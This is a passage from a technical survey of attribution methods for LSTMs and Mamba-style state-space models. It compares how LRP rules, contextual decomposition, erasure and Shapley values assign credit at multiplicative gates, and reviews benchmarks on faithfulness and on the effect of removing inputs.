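The second and third terms belong to one factor each, and as $a$ approaches zero, their shares of their sum approach $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ and $x_2/(x_1 + x_2)$. But both terms also approach zero, and the last term, which belongs to both factors, becomes the whole product. This derivation therefore divides the product in the ratio of two terms that contribute nothing to it in the limit. The derivation of signal-take-all also uses a Taylor expansion, but around a point where the gate keeps its actual value and only the signal is zero. The two derivations give different rules because they expand around different points.

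The proportional rule can assign extreme shares when the signal is negative. With a gate of 0.6 and a signal of −0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so the gate receives 6 times the relevance and the signal −5 times. Arras and colleagues needed a stabilizer of 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable on their sentiment model, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. The absolute-value rule, which they added to the comparison, avoids the problem by keeping both shares between 0 and 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume positive factors. Their preferred version also rescales each factor to its position between its minimum and maximum, so that a factor doesn't get more credit just because its values are larger. They list the half rule as a simpler alternative, with no argument beyond equal treatment. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also split a plain product equally when both factors start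 from zero.

Splitting relevance equally between a gate and its signal is harder to justify when the gate leaves the signal unchanged. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) studies networks that multiply a vector by a factor that depends on its length, and finds that the half rule conserves total relevance but can violate other consistency conditions. The rule causes a similar problem in LSTMs. Suppose a forget gate stays at 1 whatever the input, and a memory entry holds only the content of one early word. The gate changes nothing, yet the half rule takes half the relevance from the memory at each step. After ten steps, the direct path leaves the early word 1/1,024 of the relevance, and the rest goes to the gates' inputs. Researchers still use the rule where such long chains don't arise. For example, *RelP* (2025) applies it to the multiplicative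 gates in the Qwen2 and Gemma2-2B language models.

### "Not good" under every method

In the constructed network for "not good", the gate of 0.119 multiplies a signal of 0.8 to give a score of 0.095. The half rule sends 0.048 to the gate and 0.048 to "good". Inside the gate's sigmoid is the sum −2, which consists of 2 from the bias and −4 from "not". Since "not" supplied twice the sum, the epsilon rule gives it twice the gate's relevance, or 0.095, and gives the bias −0.048. The proportional rule works the same way but starts the gate with only 0.012. Here are the results for all the methods, computed before rounding:

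| Method | "not" | "good" | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0.113 | 0.014 | – | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | −0.336 | 0.095 | – | −0.241 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.305 | 0.400 | – | 0.095 |
| Erasure | −0.609 | 0.095 | – | −0.514 |
| Shapley values | −0.305 | 0.400 | – | 0.095 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | 0.095 | – | 0.095 |
| LRP, half | 0.095 | 0.048 | −0.048 (bias) | 0.095 |
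| LRP, proportional or absolute-value | 0.025 | 0.083 | −0.012 (bias) | 0.095 |
| CD | 0 | 0.705 | −0.609 (interaction) | 0.095 |
| Generalized CD | 0 | 0.095 | 0 (interaction) | 0.095 |

Excluding the squared gradient, which is never negative, "not" gets a negative value in four rows, zero in three and a positive value in two. The negative values come from methods that measure how the score would respond to a change in "not". With less of it, the gate would be more open and the score higher. Signal-take-all and generalized CD treat the gate as fixed and assign credit according to where the signal came from, so "not" gets zero because it supplied none of the signal. The original CD gives "not" zero because "not" produces no score by itself.

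The positive values are harder to justify. The half and proportional rules give the gate credit for its part in a positive score, then pass that credit to "not", the word most responsible for the gate's small value. The epsilon rule works for a $\tanh$, whose output has the same sign as its input, but a sigmoid is positive even when its input is negative. A word that closes a gate by pushing its input far below zero therefore gets positive credit.

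A small change in a word's contribution can also flip the sign of its credit. If "not" contributed −1.9 to the gate's input instead of −4, the sum would be 0.1 and the half rule would give "not" about −4.0. If it contributed −2.1, the sum would be −0.1 and "not" would get about +4.0, even though the score would only fall from 0.420 to 0.380.

This comes from using the epsilon rule on the sigmoid, not from the equal split. Dividing the gate's 0.048 in proportion to CD's shares of the sigmoid instead (0.881 for the bias and −0.762 for "not") gives −0.305 to "not" and 0.352 to the bias, while "good" keeps its 0.048. The −0.305 equals the Shapley value of "not", and the shares of the bias and "good" add up to the other Shapley value, 0.400. A rule that gives gates a share can produce sensible signs, but it also needs a better way to pass relevance through the sigmoid.

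### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared the methods on tasks for which they could specify the right attributions. An LSTM reads a sequence of two-number vectors and has to add or subtract two of the numbers. Each column here is one time step:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & 0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b & 0 \\
n_1 & n_2 & 0 & n_4 & n_5 & 0 & n_7
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The two relevant numbers, $n_a$ and $n_b$, are at random positions in the top row, and the bottom row contains fillers. The original version used markers to identify the two numbers, but Arras and colleagues removed them because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get. For addition, the target is $n_a + n_b$, and all the numbers have absolute values between 0.5 and 1 and can be positive or negative. For subtraction, the target is $n_a - n_b$, and all the numbers are positive. An LSTM can solve addition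 without tracking the order of the two numbers, but for subtraction it has to track which came first.

The networks had one hidden unit, a linear output without a bias, and 17 trainable parameters. The training set had 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and the test set had 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. For each task, Arras and colleagues collected 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001 on validation data. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached a good solution.

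A correct attribution should rise and fall with the number at each of the two relevant positions and be zero at the fillers. The table gives the correlation between attribution and number at each relevant position, and the two positions' combined share of total absolute attribution. All values are percentages averaged over the 50 networks. Erasure here means replacing a vector with zeros.

| Method | Addition: first | Second | Share | Subtraction: first | Second | Share |
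|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Erasure | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
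| CD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

Four methods pass the addition test, but only gradient times input and signal-take-all also pass the subtraction test. Spreading attribution evenly over 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% on the two relevant positions, so the proportional and absolute-value rules hardly distinguish those positions from the fillers. CD's average for the first number has the wrong sign, although its results varied widely across networks (standard deviation 39 points).

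Arras and colleagues suggest that erasure fails because the network always had two relevant numbers in training and doesn't work properly when one is missing. This can explain the weak correlation for the second number, but not why about three quarters of erasure's attribution goes to the fillers, since both relevant numbers are still there when a filler is erased. The zero vector that replaces an erased number is a likelier cause, because every training vector had exactly one non-zero entry. In the subtraction task the fillers were also always positive, so a network could have learned to use them to keep its gates in position. That would have been harder in the addition task, where the fillers had mixed signs and erasure worked. If this is right, erasure measured real changes in the output, but on inputs that the network would never receive.

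For CD, they suspect that saturated gates made its linearization inaccurate, which is plausible. But CD may also have failed because it is designed to remove interactions with the context from a word's score. The network subtracts $n_b$ only because another number came first, so part of what happens to $n_b$ is such an interaction. The comparison did not include generalized CD, which keeps the products of a word's signal and the context's gate. Running it on the same 100 networks would help to distinguish the two explanations.

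Saturated gates would also explain why gradient times input does so well. A saturated gate has almost no slope, so nearly all of the gradient flows through the signals, and the method gives almost the same result as signal-take-all. Its success here is little evidence of how well it would work on networks whose gates are half open.

The test gives clear results, but it is narrow. Its targets are only sums and differences, and its correct answer gives no credit for determining which number came first, which favours methods that leave gates out. Arras and colleagues consider passing the test necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting a method in more complex cases. On the counterfactual view, even its necessity is debatable, because a number that changes how the network treats a later number has had an effect.

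An LSTM with one memory cell is also a special case, since the LSTMs people use for text have hundreds. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that signal-take-all does worse on these tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, and that it can also do worse on addition when all the numbers are positive. The chapter suggests that in these cases the gates may store the values of the numbers. If they do, a gate carries information as well as controlling its flow, and the main argument for giving it no credit no longer holds.

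Finally, the comparison came from LRP's developers. Arras had proposed signal-take-all, and two of her three co-authors had helped to introduce LRP. They seem to have treated the rivals with care, since they made a small change to CD's published code that consistently improved its results. Still, they chose a task on which their own rule does well. They also tested the proportional rule on standard LSTMs, where signals can be negative, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues had designed their version for positive factors and a modified network. The evidence does count against all three rival rules on a standard LSTM. In deletion tests on the sentiment model, removing words in the order these rules ranked them was almost equivalent to removing them in a random order.

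### Changing the LSTM instead of the rule

Arjona-Medina and colleagues use attribution to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them. They train an LSTM to predict the total reward of a sequence of actions, attribute that prediction to the individual steps, and give each step its share of the reward. No redistribution changes the optimal behaviour, but a good one makes learning much faster.

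For LRP, they modify the LSTM so that a signal has only one route back to the input. The forget gate is always 1, and the candidate is always positive and depends only on the current input. The input and output gates receive only the network's own earlier outputs, never the current input. Negative biases keep the memory from growing steadily over the sequence. The final memory is then a plain sum of input gate times candidate, and with the gate treated as a weight, the relevance of step $t$ is

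$$
R_t = \frac{i_t\, g_t}{\sum_{\tau} i_\tau\, g_\tau}\, R
$$

This expression is exact for a single memory cell, but it does not determine how to assign credit for the gate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that using gates while giving them no relevance may lead to inconsistencies, and their simplest variant has no gates.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* gives an example of such an inconsistency. An agent moves left and right along a line and has to pick up a Moneybag and then as many Coins as possible. Only Coins collected after the Moneybag count. The LSTM, which had no forget or output gate, learned to store the Moneybag and use it to open the input gate of a Coin counter. Signal-take-all gave the Moneybag no relevance. The proportional and half rules assigned relevance to the Moneybag and to the moves that led to it, though a small amount remained in the input gate at the first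 step.

Like "not" in the constructed network, the Moneybag affects the result only through a gate, except that it opens the gate. Suppose the agent collects it and then three Coins worth 1 each. Signal-take-all gives each Coin 1 and the Moneybag 0, which correctly describes what the counter added up. Erasure gives the Moneybag 3, because the total would be zero without it. Shapley values give it 1.5 and each Coin 0.5. A credit of 0 is the least useful for teaching the agent, because it provides no immediate reward for collecting the Moneybag, on which all the other rewards depend.

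Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer a method that doesn't divide a product's credit between its factors. They train the LSTM to predict the final total at every step, and each step's attribution is the change in the prediction when that step arrives. The prediction should jump when the agent picks up the Moneybag, since Coins are then worth something. A sentiment model trained this way could lower its forecast as soon as it read "not". But the method requires a network trained to make such forecasts, so it can't explain an existing classifier trained only on its final output. All their experiments used this method, so the faster learning they report isn't evidence for any LRP rule.

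### Measuring what passes through the gates

One part of the dispute is a question of fact. Suppose a gate and signal have the values $g_1$ and $s_1$ with a word present and $g_0$ and $s_0$ without it. The change in their product is

$$
g_1 s_1 - g_0 s_0 = (g_1 - g_0)\, s_0 + g_0\, (s_1 - s_0) + (g_1 - g_0)(s_1 - s_0)
$$

The first term is the word's effect through the gate alone, the second is its effect through the signal alone, and the third is the effect that depends on both together. For "not" in the constructed network, the first term is −0.609 and the others are zero.

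One could measure the same three quantities for a whole trained LSTM by running it once with the word and once with a placeholder vector in its place, so that the positions match, and recording all the gates. Two more runs would combine the gates from one version with the signals from the other. On the "not good" phrases that Arras and colleagues generated, this would show how much of a negation's effect signal-take-all leaves out. The choice of rule matters little in practice if nearly all of the effect comes through the signals, but if much of it comes through the gates, signal-take-all is a poor guide to negation, however well it does at subtraction.

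Which word's score should include the −0.609 is a matter of convention, since no measurement can determine it. Each method's convention suits a different question. An editor who wants to know what would happen if "not" were cut needs erasure, while a developer tracing where the remaining positive evidence came from needs signal-take-all.

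## The same methods in Mamba and other state-space models

Newer recurrent models also use gates that multiply signals, so attribution methods have to divide credit for the same kind of product. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a recurrent language model that competes with transformers. It is a state-space model, which carries its running state forward through a linear recurrence. The version with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% accuracy on six standard tasks, compared with 59.1% for a transformer of the same size trained on the same text.

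### A linear recurrence with input-dependent coefficients

Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each entry of its vectors, called a channel. In one channel, the input at position $t$ is a single number $x_t$, and the state $h_t$ is a short vector:

$$
h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t \cdot h_t
$$

Older state-space models use the same coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ at every position, so they can't skip a word based on what it is. Mamba computes the coefficients at each position from the full input vector at that position. The most important quantity is a step size $\Delta_t$, which determines how much of the old state is kept. In the simplest case the fraction kept is $e^{-\Delta_t}$, so a step size of 0.05 keeps 95% of the state and a step size of 3 keeps 5%.

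Gu and Dao call this mechanism selection. They tested it on a task in which a network has to copy certain tokens and ignore the others scattered between them. In a simple architecture without gates, changing from fixed to input-dependent coefficients raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. They also prove that, with one number per state and certain fixed settings, the recurrence becomes

$$
g_t = \sigma(\text{linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t
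$$

This is the GRU's update, except that the gate doesn't depend on the previous state and the candidate is simply the input.

The recurrence is one part of a larger block. The block first applies a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few positions before it, and then the SiLU function, $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. After the recurrence, the block multiplies the result by an output gate computed from the current position with another SiLU. A full network stacks many such blocks.

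| | LSTM | Mamba block |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the old memory | Forget gate, 0 to 1 | $a_t$, 0 to 1 |
| New content | $\tanh$ of the current word and previous hidden state | Current input after convolution and SiLU |
| What sets the coefficients | Current word and previous hidden state | Input at the current position |
| Function applied to the memory | $\tanh$ | None |
| Output gate | 0 to 1 | From about −0.28 upwards, with no upper limit |

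Unlike an LSTM, a Mamba block has no direct path from its hidden state to its gates and candidate, so a negation such as "not" can affect what the block writes at "good" only through the convolution, or because an earlier block has already mixed "not" into the vector at "good".

### Hidden attention

With the coefficients held at their actual values, each output of the recurrence is a weighted sum of the inputs up to that position:

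$$
y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = c_i \cdot \Big( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k \odot b_j \Big)
$$

Cell decomposition gave the same kind of sum for the LSTM's memory, but an LSTM then applies a $\tanh$ to that memory, whereas here the weights give the output exactly.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, treat the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ as an attention matrix. They average the matrices over all channels, add the identity matrix for the connection that skips the block, and multiply the results from successive blocks. This gives each input position one weight, which is the same for every class. A second version multiplies the averaged weights by averaged gradients for a chosen class and keeps only the positive values.

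Averaging the weights across channels loses a lot of information. The tiny vision model that Ali and colleagues mention has 384 channels per block, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 for the same position, the average is zero even if both channels affect the prediction. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ also describes how much of the content at position $j$ would get through, whatever that content is. Murdoch and colleagues object that attention weights don't show which class a word supports, and this objection therefore also applies to the version without a class.

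### Where conservation breaks

*MambaLRP* starts from gradient times input and looks for the parts of the network where incoming and outgoing relevance differ. Linear layers conserve relevance apart from their biases, and so does the recurrence when its coefficients are held fixed. Conservation fails at the SiLU function, the input-dependent coefficients and the output gate.

For SiLU, gradient times input equals the function's value, $\sigma(z)\,z$, plus an extra term, $\sigma'(z)\,z^2$. At $z = 2$ the value is 1.76, but gradient times input is 2.18. At $z = -2$ the value is −0.24, but gradient times input is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, which passes all relevance through SiLU unchanged, as relevance propagation already does for the LSTM's $\tanh$.

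A word affects the output both by supplying the signal $x_t$ and by helping to set the coefficients $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$. Gradient times input adds up both effects. MambaLRP uses the signal-take-all rule, which treats the coefficients as constants and divides the relevance of $h_t$ between the old state and the new input in proportion to what each contributed.

At the output gate, where gradient times input doubles the relevance, MambaLRP applies the half rule.

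The user tells the software which values to treat as constants, then computes gradient times input as usual. On a model with 130 million parameters, without specially optimised code, this took 0.43 seconds per explanation on average, compared with 22.8 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 steps.

### Why the half rule works better here than in an LSTM

In the LSTM version of "not good", the half rule gave "not" positive credit for closing the gate. Mamba's output gate avoids this problem because SiLU, unlike a sigmoid, has the same sign as its input. Suppose the gate's input is $u$, of which "not" supplied $n$, and the gate multiplies a signal $s$. The two versions give "not" this much relevance:

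$$
\text{sigmoid gate:}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{n}{u}\,\sigma(u)\,s, \qquad\qquad \text{SiLU gate:}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\,\sigma(u)\,s
$$

With SiLU, $u$ cancels out, so the sign no longer jumps near $u = 0$, and a word that lowers the gate on a positive signal always gets a negative score.

The constructed network for "not good" has a bias of 2, a contribution of −4 from "not" and a signal of 0.8. With a SiLU gate, its score is −0.191, compared with 1.409 without "not". The half rule assigns −0.191 to "not", −0.095 to "good" and 0.095 to the bias. Signal-take-all assigns 0 to "not" and −0.191 to "good", which makes "good" look like the only evidence against "positive".

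The rule halves relevance only once per Mamba block, however far apart the two words are, because the block applies its output gate after the recurrence. In an LSTM, the rule halves relevance at every step back along the memory.

The experiments in *MambaLRP* favour the half rule too. They compared three treatments of the output gate on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and on the ImageNet collection of photographs. A higher score means that removing words or pixels in the order of their attribution changed the class score more as it should:

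| Treatment of the output gate | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Gate held constant (signal-take-all) | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No correction, so relevance doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |

Signal-take-all conserves relevance but still did worse than leaving the doubling in place, so conservation can't be the whole reason the half rule works. Another likely reason is that the output gate carries its own information, which signal-take-all discards by holding the gate constant.

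The same argument casts doubt on giving the coefficients no relevance, as MambaLRP does. If an earlier block has mixed "not" into the vector at "good", "not" could shrink the step size there and keep "good" out of the state. MambaLRP would give "not" no credit for this, even though selection is what made the copying task solvable. In the ablation, using the full gradient through the coefficients is much worse than ignoring it, with the SST-2 score falling from 1.978 to 0.577, but the ablation doesn't test a rule that gives the coefficients a moderate share of the relevance.

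### Faithfulness results on text

*MambaLRP* tests the method on models fine-tuned for four tasks: SST-2, identifying a medical profession from a biography, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and recognising the emotion in a tweet. The test masks the tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and tracks the score of the predicted class. The result is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. These are the results for the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters:

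| Method | SST-2 | Biographies | SNLI | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 |
| Hidden attention | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 |
| LRP without the rules for Mamba | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 |
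| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 |

MambaLRP scores highest on every task and also leads at 1.4 billion parameters. Its improvement over ordinary LRP ranges from about 11% for emotions to 41% for film reviews. Two of its developers, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, had also worked on signal-take-all for LSTMs. The team had to write its own text versions of both hidden-attention methods, so another implementation of those might score somewhat differently.

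For Mamba, gradient times input did worse than a random order on three of the four tasks. It had been nearly perfect for the LSTMs that added and subtracted numbers, probably because their gates were saturated and blocked the gradient. Mamba's coefficients evidently don't block it in the same way.

In one example, the text given to the model contained the sentence "The passkey is 6300" and, much earlier, an instruction to pass the key to room 6300. When asked for the passkey, the model answered correctly, but MambaLRP traced part of the answer to the room number. The answer alone can't show which sentence the model used, because both contain the same number. Changing only the room number would independently check this attribution.

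### LaTIM: a forward split into token contributions

During the forward pass, *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits a block's output at each position $i$ into a sum of vectors, one from each position $j$ up to $i$. It separates the terms of the convolution, applies SiLU to each, and carries each term through the recurrence, using the actual coefficients. It then multiplies the result by the actual output gate and the output weights.

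Only the SiLU step is inexact, because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. If the convolution adds 2 from one word and −1 from another, the network computes $\text{SiLU}(1) = 0.731$, whereas $\text{SiLU}(2) + \text{SiLU}(-1) = 1.762 - 0.269 = 1.493$. Pitorro and Treviso also tried Taylor expansions around zero, but these gave larger errors.

CD's linearization would avoid this error, since it gives the two words shares of 1.381 and −0.650, which add up to exactly 0.731. Pitorro and Treviso instead avoided the error by removing SiLU from the model and continuing its training. Translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on the COMET scale). The attributions also matched known word alignments about equally well, so by that measure the approximation does little harm.

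Like CD, LaTIM splits hidden vectors during the forward pass, but it doesn't split the gates. It keeps every coefficient whole and credits the product of coefficient and signal to the word that supplied the signal, as generalized CD does in its main analysis. The vector for a phrase is therefore the sum of its words' vectors, with no interaction term. But LaTIM computes the contributions of all positions in one pass, while CD needs a pass for each phrase.

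LaTIM still has to reduce each vector to a number. Its simplest version uses the vector's length, which has no sign and isn't tied to a class. Another version, ALTI-Logit, measures how much the vector raises the score of the next token and combines the results from all layers. Combining layers matters because the vector at position $j$ in a higher layer contains information from earlier words as well as word $j$, so a map of a single layer doesn't give attributions to the input.

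Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens and checked whether attribution methods traced each copied token to its original. For the first version of Mamba, average precision was 0.41 to 0.47 for the LaTIM variants, 0.36 for hidden attention and 0.22 for MambaLRP. For Mamba-2, a later version with simpler coefficients, LaTIM reached 0.70 to 0.86 and hidden attention 0.49. However, the methods being tested influenced what counted as correct, because the test also accepted the original token's neighbours after the heat maps had shown the models using them.

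The results on translation are more mixed. Here are the alignment error rates (lower is better) for German–English sentences with reference alignments, using the first version of Mamba.

| Method | 130M parameters | 370M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP, whole network | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit), whole network | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| LaTIM (vector length), best layer | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hidden attention, best layer | 0.84 | 0.85 |

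LaTIM has the lowest error when one can choose the best layer, but MambaLRP does better when both methods explain the whole network, as it did in the four other whole-network comparisons. Comparison with word alignments tests plausibility more than faithfulness. A translation model may choose a noun partly because of the verb. A faithful method should then mark the verb, but this would count as an error.

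### Newer methods for images and video

Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas, but they test only vision and video models. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, adapt DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier. They explain the change in class score from a reference image, and they give the coefficients a share of it. When a product $ab$ changes from its reference value $a^0 b^0$, their rule is

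$$
R_a = b^0\, \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta a\, \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\, \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta a\, \Delta b
$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect. In the LSTM version of "not good", with both words absent from the reference, this rule would give "not" −0.305 and "good" 0.400, the same as their Shapley values. The rule accounts for what MambaLRP's treatment of the coefficients leaves out, but it depends on a reference.

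On ImageNet, MambaLIFT scored higher than MambaLRP when the test replaced pixels with the mean colour, but the two were about equal when the test blurred the pixels instead. Kakati and Puhan conclude that the advantage depends on how the test removes pixels. Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, explain the predictions of VideoMamba, a video classifier that predicts from the state at a single position. They unroll the recurrence at that position into one contribution per token, as cell decomposition does for an LSTM's final memory. This split of the state is exact within each block, but turning it into contributions to the class score requires an approximation because later blocks transform the result. READ needs only one forward pass, which matters for long videos, and Trędowicz and colleagues report that its faithfulness is competitive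 with that of methods that need more computation.

### xLSTM, RWKV and hybrid models

Similar methods could work for other recurrent language models. *MambaLRP* proposes its rules for any network with similar components, including the recurrent language model RWKV. Pitorro and Treviso suggest LaTIM for the mLSTM layer of xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. They expect that hybrid models, which combine Mamba layers with attention, may need a modified method. Neither paper tests its method on any of these models.

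Gu and Dao describe RWKV's main mechanism as a ratio of two state-space models with fixed coefficients. Because the coefficients are fixed, words don't change how much the model forgets, so attribution doesn't need to credit them for it. However, every earlier word contributes to the denominator as well as the numerator. Holding the denominator constant would give a simple sum over words, but it would again leave out part of each word's effect.

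## What it means for a word to be absent

To measure what a word contributed, a method needs a second state in which the word contributes nothing. Attribution methods differ in how they define that state, as well as in how they treat gates, and the choice is often hidden in a default setting. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as ways of simulating the removal of inputs, and shows that the removal technique can be swapped between them. Changing only this technique can change the attributions for the same network and sentence.

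### Where each method puts its zero

Erasure explicitly compares the original sentence with one in which a word is absent. Omission deletes the word, while occlusion keeps the sentence the same length and replaces the word's vector with zeros. These differ for an LSTM because it still processes the zero vector as a step, computing the gates and the candidate from the previous hidden state and the biases. If the forget gate has a bias of 1 and the hidden state adds nothing, the gate keeps 73% of the memory at that step, so occlusion can also reduce what the memory retains from earlier words. Omission skips the step, but it makes the next word follow a different word than it did in the original sentence.

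Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, and they defend zero vectors for text by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. They concede that a sequence of zero vectors isn't a valid input. Gradient times input implicitly uses the same zero baseline.

LRP has no baseline setting, but zero serves as its reference, because its epsilon rule gives a zero input no relevance. Suppose a word vector is the single number 3, its weight is 2 and there is no bias, so the score is 6. Now add 1 to every word vector in the vocabulary and set the bias to −2. The score is still 6, but LRP now attributes 8 to the word and −2 to the bias. The word's attribution also changes from 6 to 8 under gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and occlusion with zeros. Word vectors can be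 shifted in an LSTM too without changing its scores, because every step adds the terms of exactly one word vector to the biases, so the biases can be adjusted to cancel the shift. Omission would give the same attributions as before, since it only compares sequences of actual words.

CD uses zero as the reference for the signal and the value that the bias alone would produce as the reference for the gate. In the constructed network for "not good", this gives "good" a score of 0.705. If the usual word before "good" were "very", and "very" left a hidden state of −0.5, the gate would be 0.982 and the score 0.786. The 0.705 is therefore the score of "good" with no context, which may differ from its score in an ordinary context.

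### One sentence, four kinds of absence

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses the example review "It's a masterpiece." The probabilities below are invented to show how the attribution of "masterpiece" can vary. The model gives the full sentence a 0.98 probability of being "positive".

| Replacement | Input to the model | Probability of "positive" | Attribution |
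|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It's a. | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Zero vector | It's a (zeros). | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Unknown-word token | It's a (unknown word). | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Plausible substitutes | It's a classic / film / failure. | 0.70 on average | 0.28 |

For the last row, a language model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "classic", 0.3 to "film" and 0.2 to "failure". The classifier's outputs for the three sentences are 0.97, 0.70 and 0.04.

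Deleting the word gives the model's prediction for the broken sentence that remains. Replacing its vector with zeros gives the prediction when the step takes place without any content from a word. Replacing the word with the unknown-word token gives the prediction for a review that used a word outside the vocabulary. If the training text contained this token in place of rare words, the model has learned something about it, and rare words may be more common in one class. Replacing "masterpiece" with words that usually appear in that position shows how it compares with them.

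Harbecke and Alt imagine a model that classifies ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then lower the score for "positive", while deleting words from a negative review would change nothing. The attributions would mostly reflect the model's response to bad grammar.

### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

The same problem arises with any input unlike the training data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.979 to 0.890. This cuts the odds from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, a large effect to attribute to a comma. They argue that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so erasure overestimates the importance of unimportant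 words.

A defender of erasure can reply that removing the comma did change the output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity about what lowered its confidence. They object, however, that people expect an attribution to show what the model learned from data. Suppose we train a classifier on single words and explain its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token that never appeared in training. Every attribution then depends on the model's output for that token, and the random starting weights and training settings determine that output, rather than the training data.

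For LSTMs, the evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a word is deleted or its vector is set to zero. Arras and colleagues got similar results with both methods in their deletion test on film reviews. Poerner and colleagues found that the better method depended on the task. When their LSTM predicted the number of a verb correctly, erasing single words gave the subject the highest attribution in 86% of cases with zero vectors and 79% with deletion. They suspect that a placeholder disrupts syntax less than a missing word. In their test on texts made of ten sentences from different Yelp reviews, deletion did better, with 85% against 74% for zero vectors.

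### Input reduction

If an attribution identifies unimportant words, removing them should leave the important ones. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Score the importance of every word by erasure, using the probability of the predicted label.
2. Remove the least important word.
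3. Compute the importance of the remaining words again, and repeat for as long as the predicted label stays the same.

To save time, they estimated importance with gradient times input. They report that this removed the same words as measuring importance by actual erasure. They then widened the search, considering up to five of the least important words at each step, to look for the shortest text that kept the label.

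Feng and colleagues used three models, all containing LSTMs. One answers questions by selecting a span from a paragraph. Another, used on the SNLI dataset, predicts whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The third answers questions about photographs. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact.

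Reduced texts averaged 2.3 words for questions about paragraphs, 1.5 for hypotheses and 2.3 for questions about photographs. Confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", while the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another paragraph said where two football teams had practised, and the question was where the Broncos had. "Broncos" was the first word removed. The question could then refer to either team, but the model kept giving the right answer with about the same confidence as the question shrank to "Where did practice Super?"

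For each task, Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the original texts and another saw the reduced ones. The table gives the workers' accuracy in per cent, except for paragraphs, where it gives a score for overlap with the correct answer. The last column shows their results after the attempted remedy described below.

| Task | Original | Reduced | Reduced, after remedy |
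|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about paragraphs | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Hypothesis follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Hypothesis does neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
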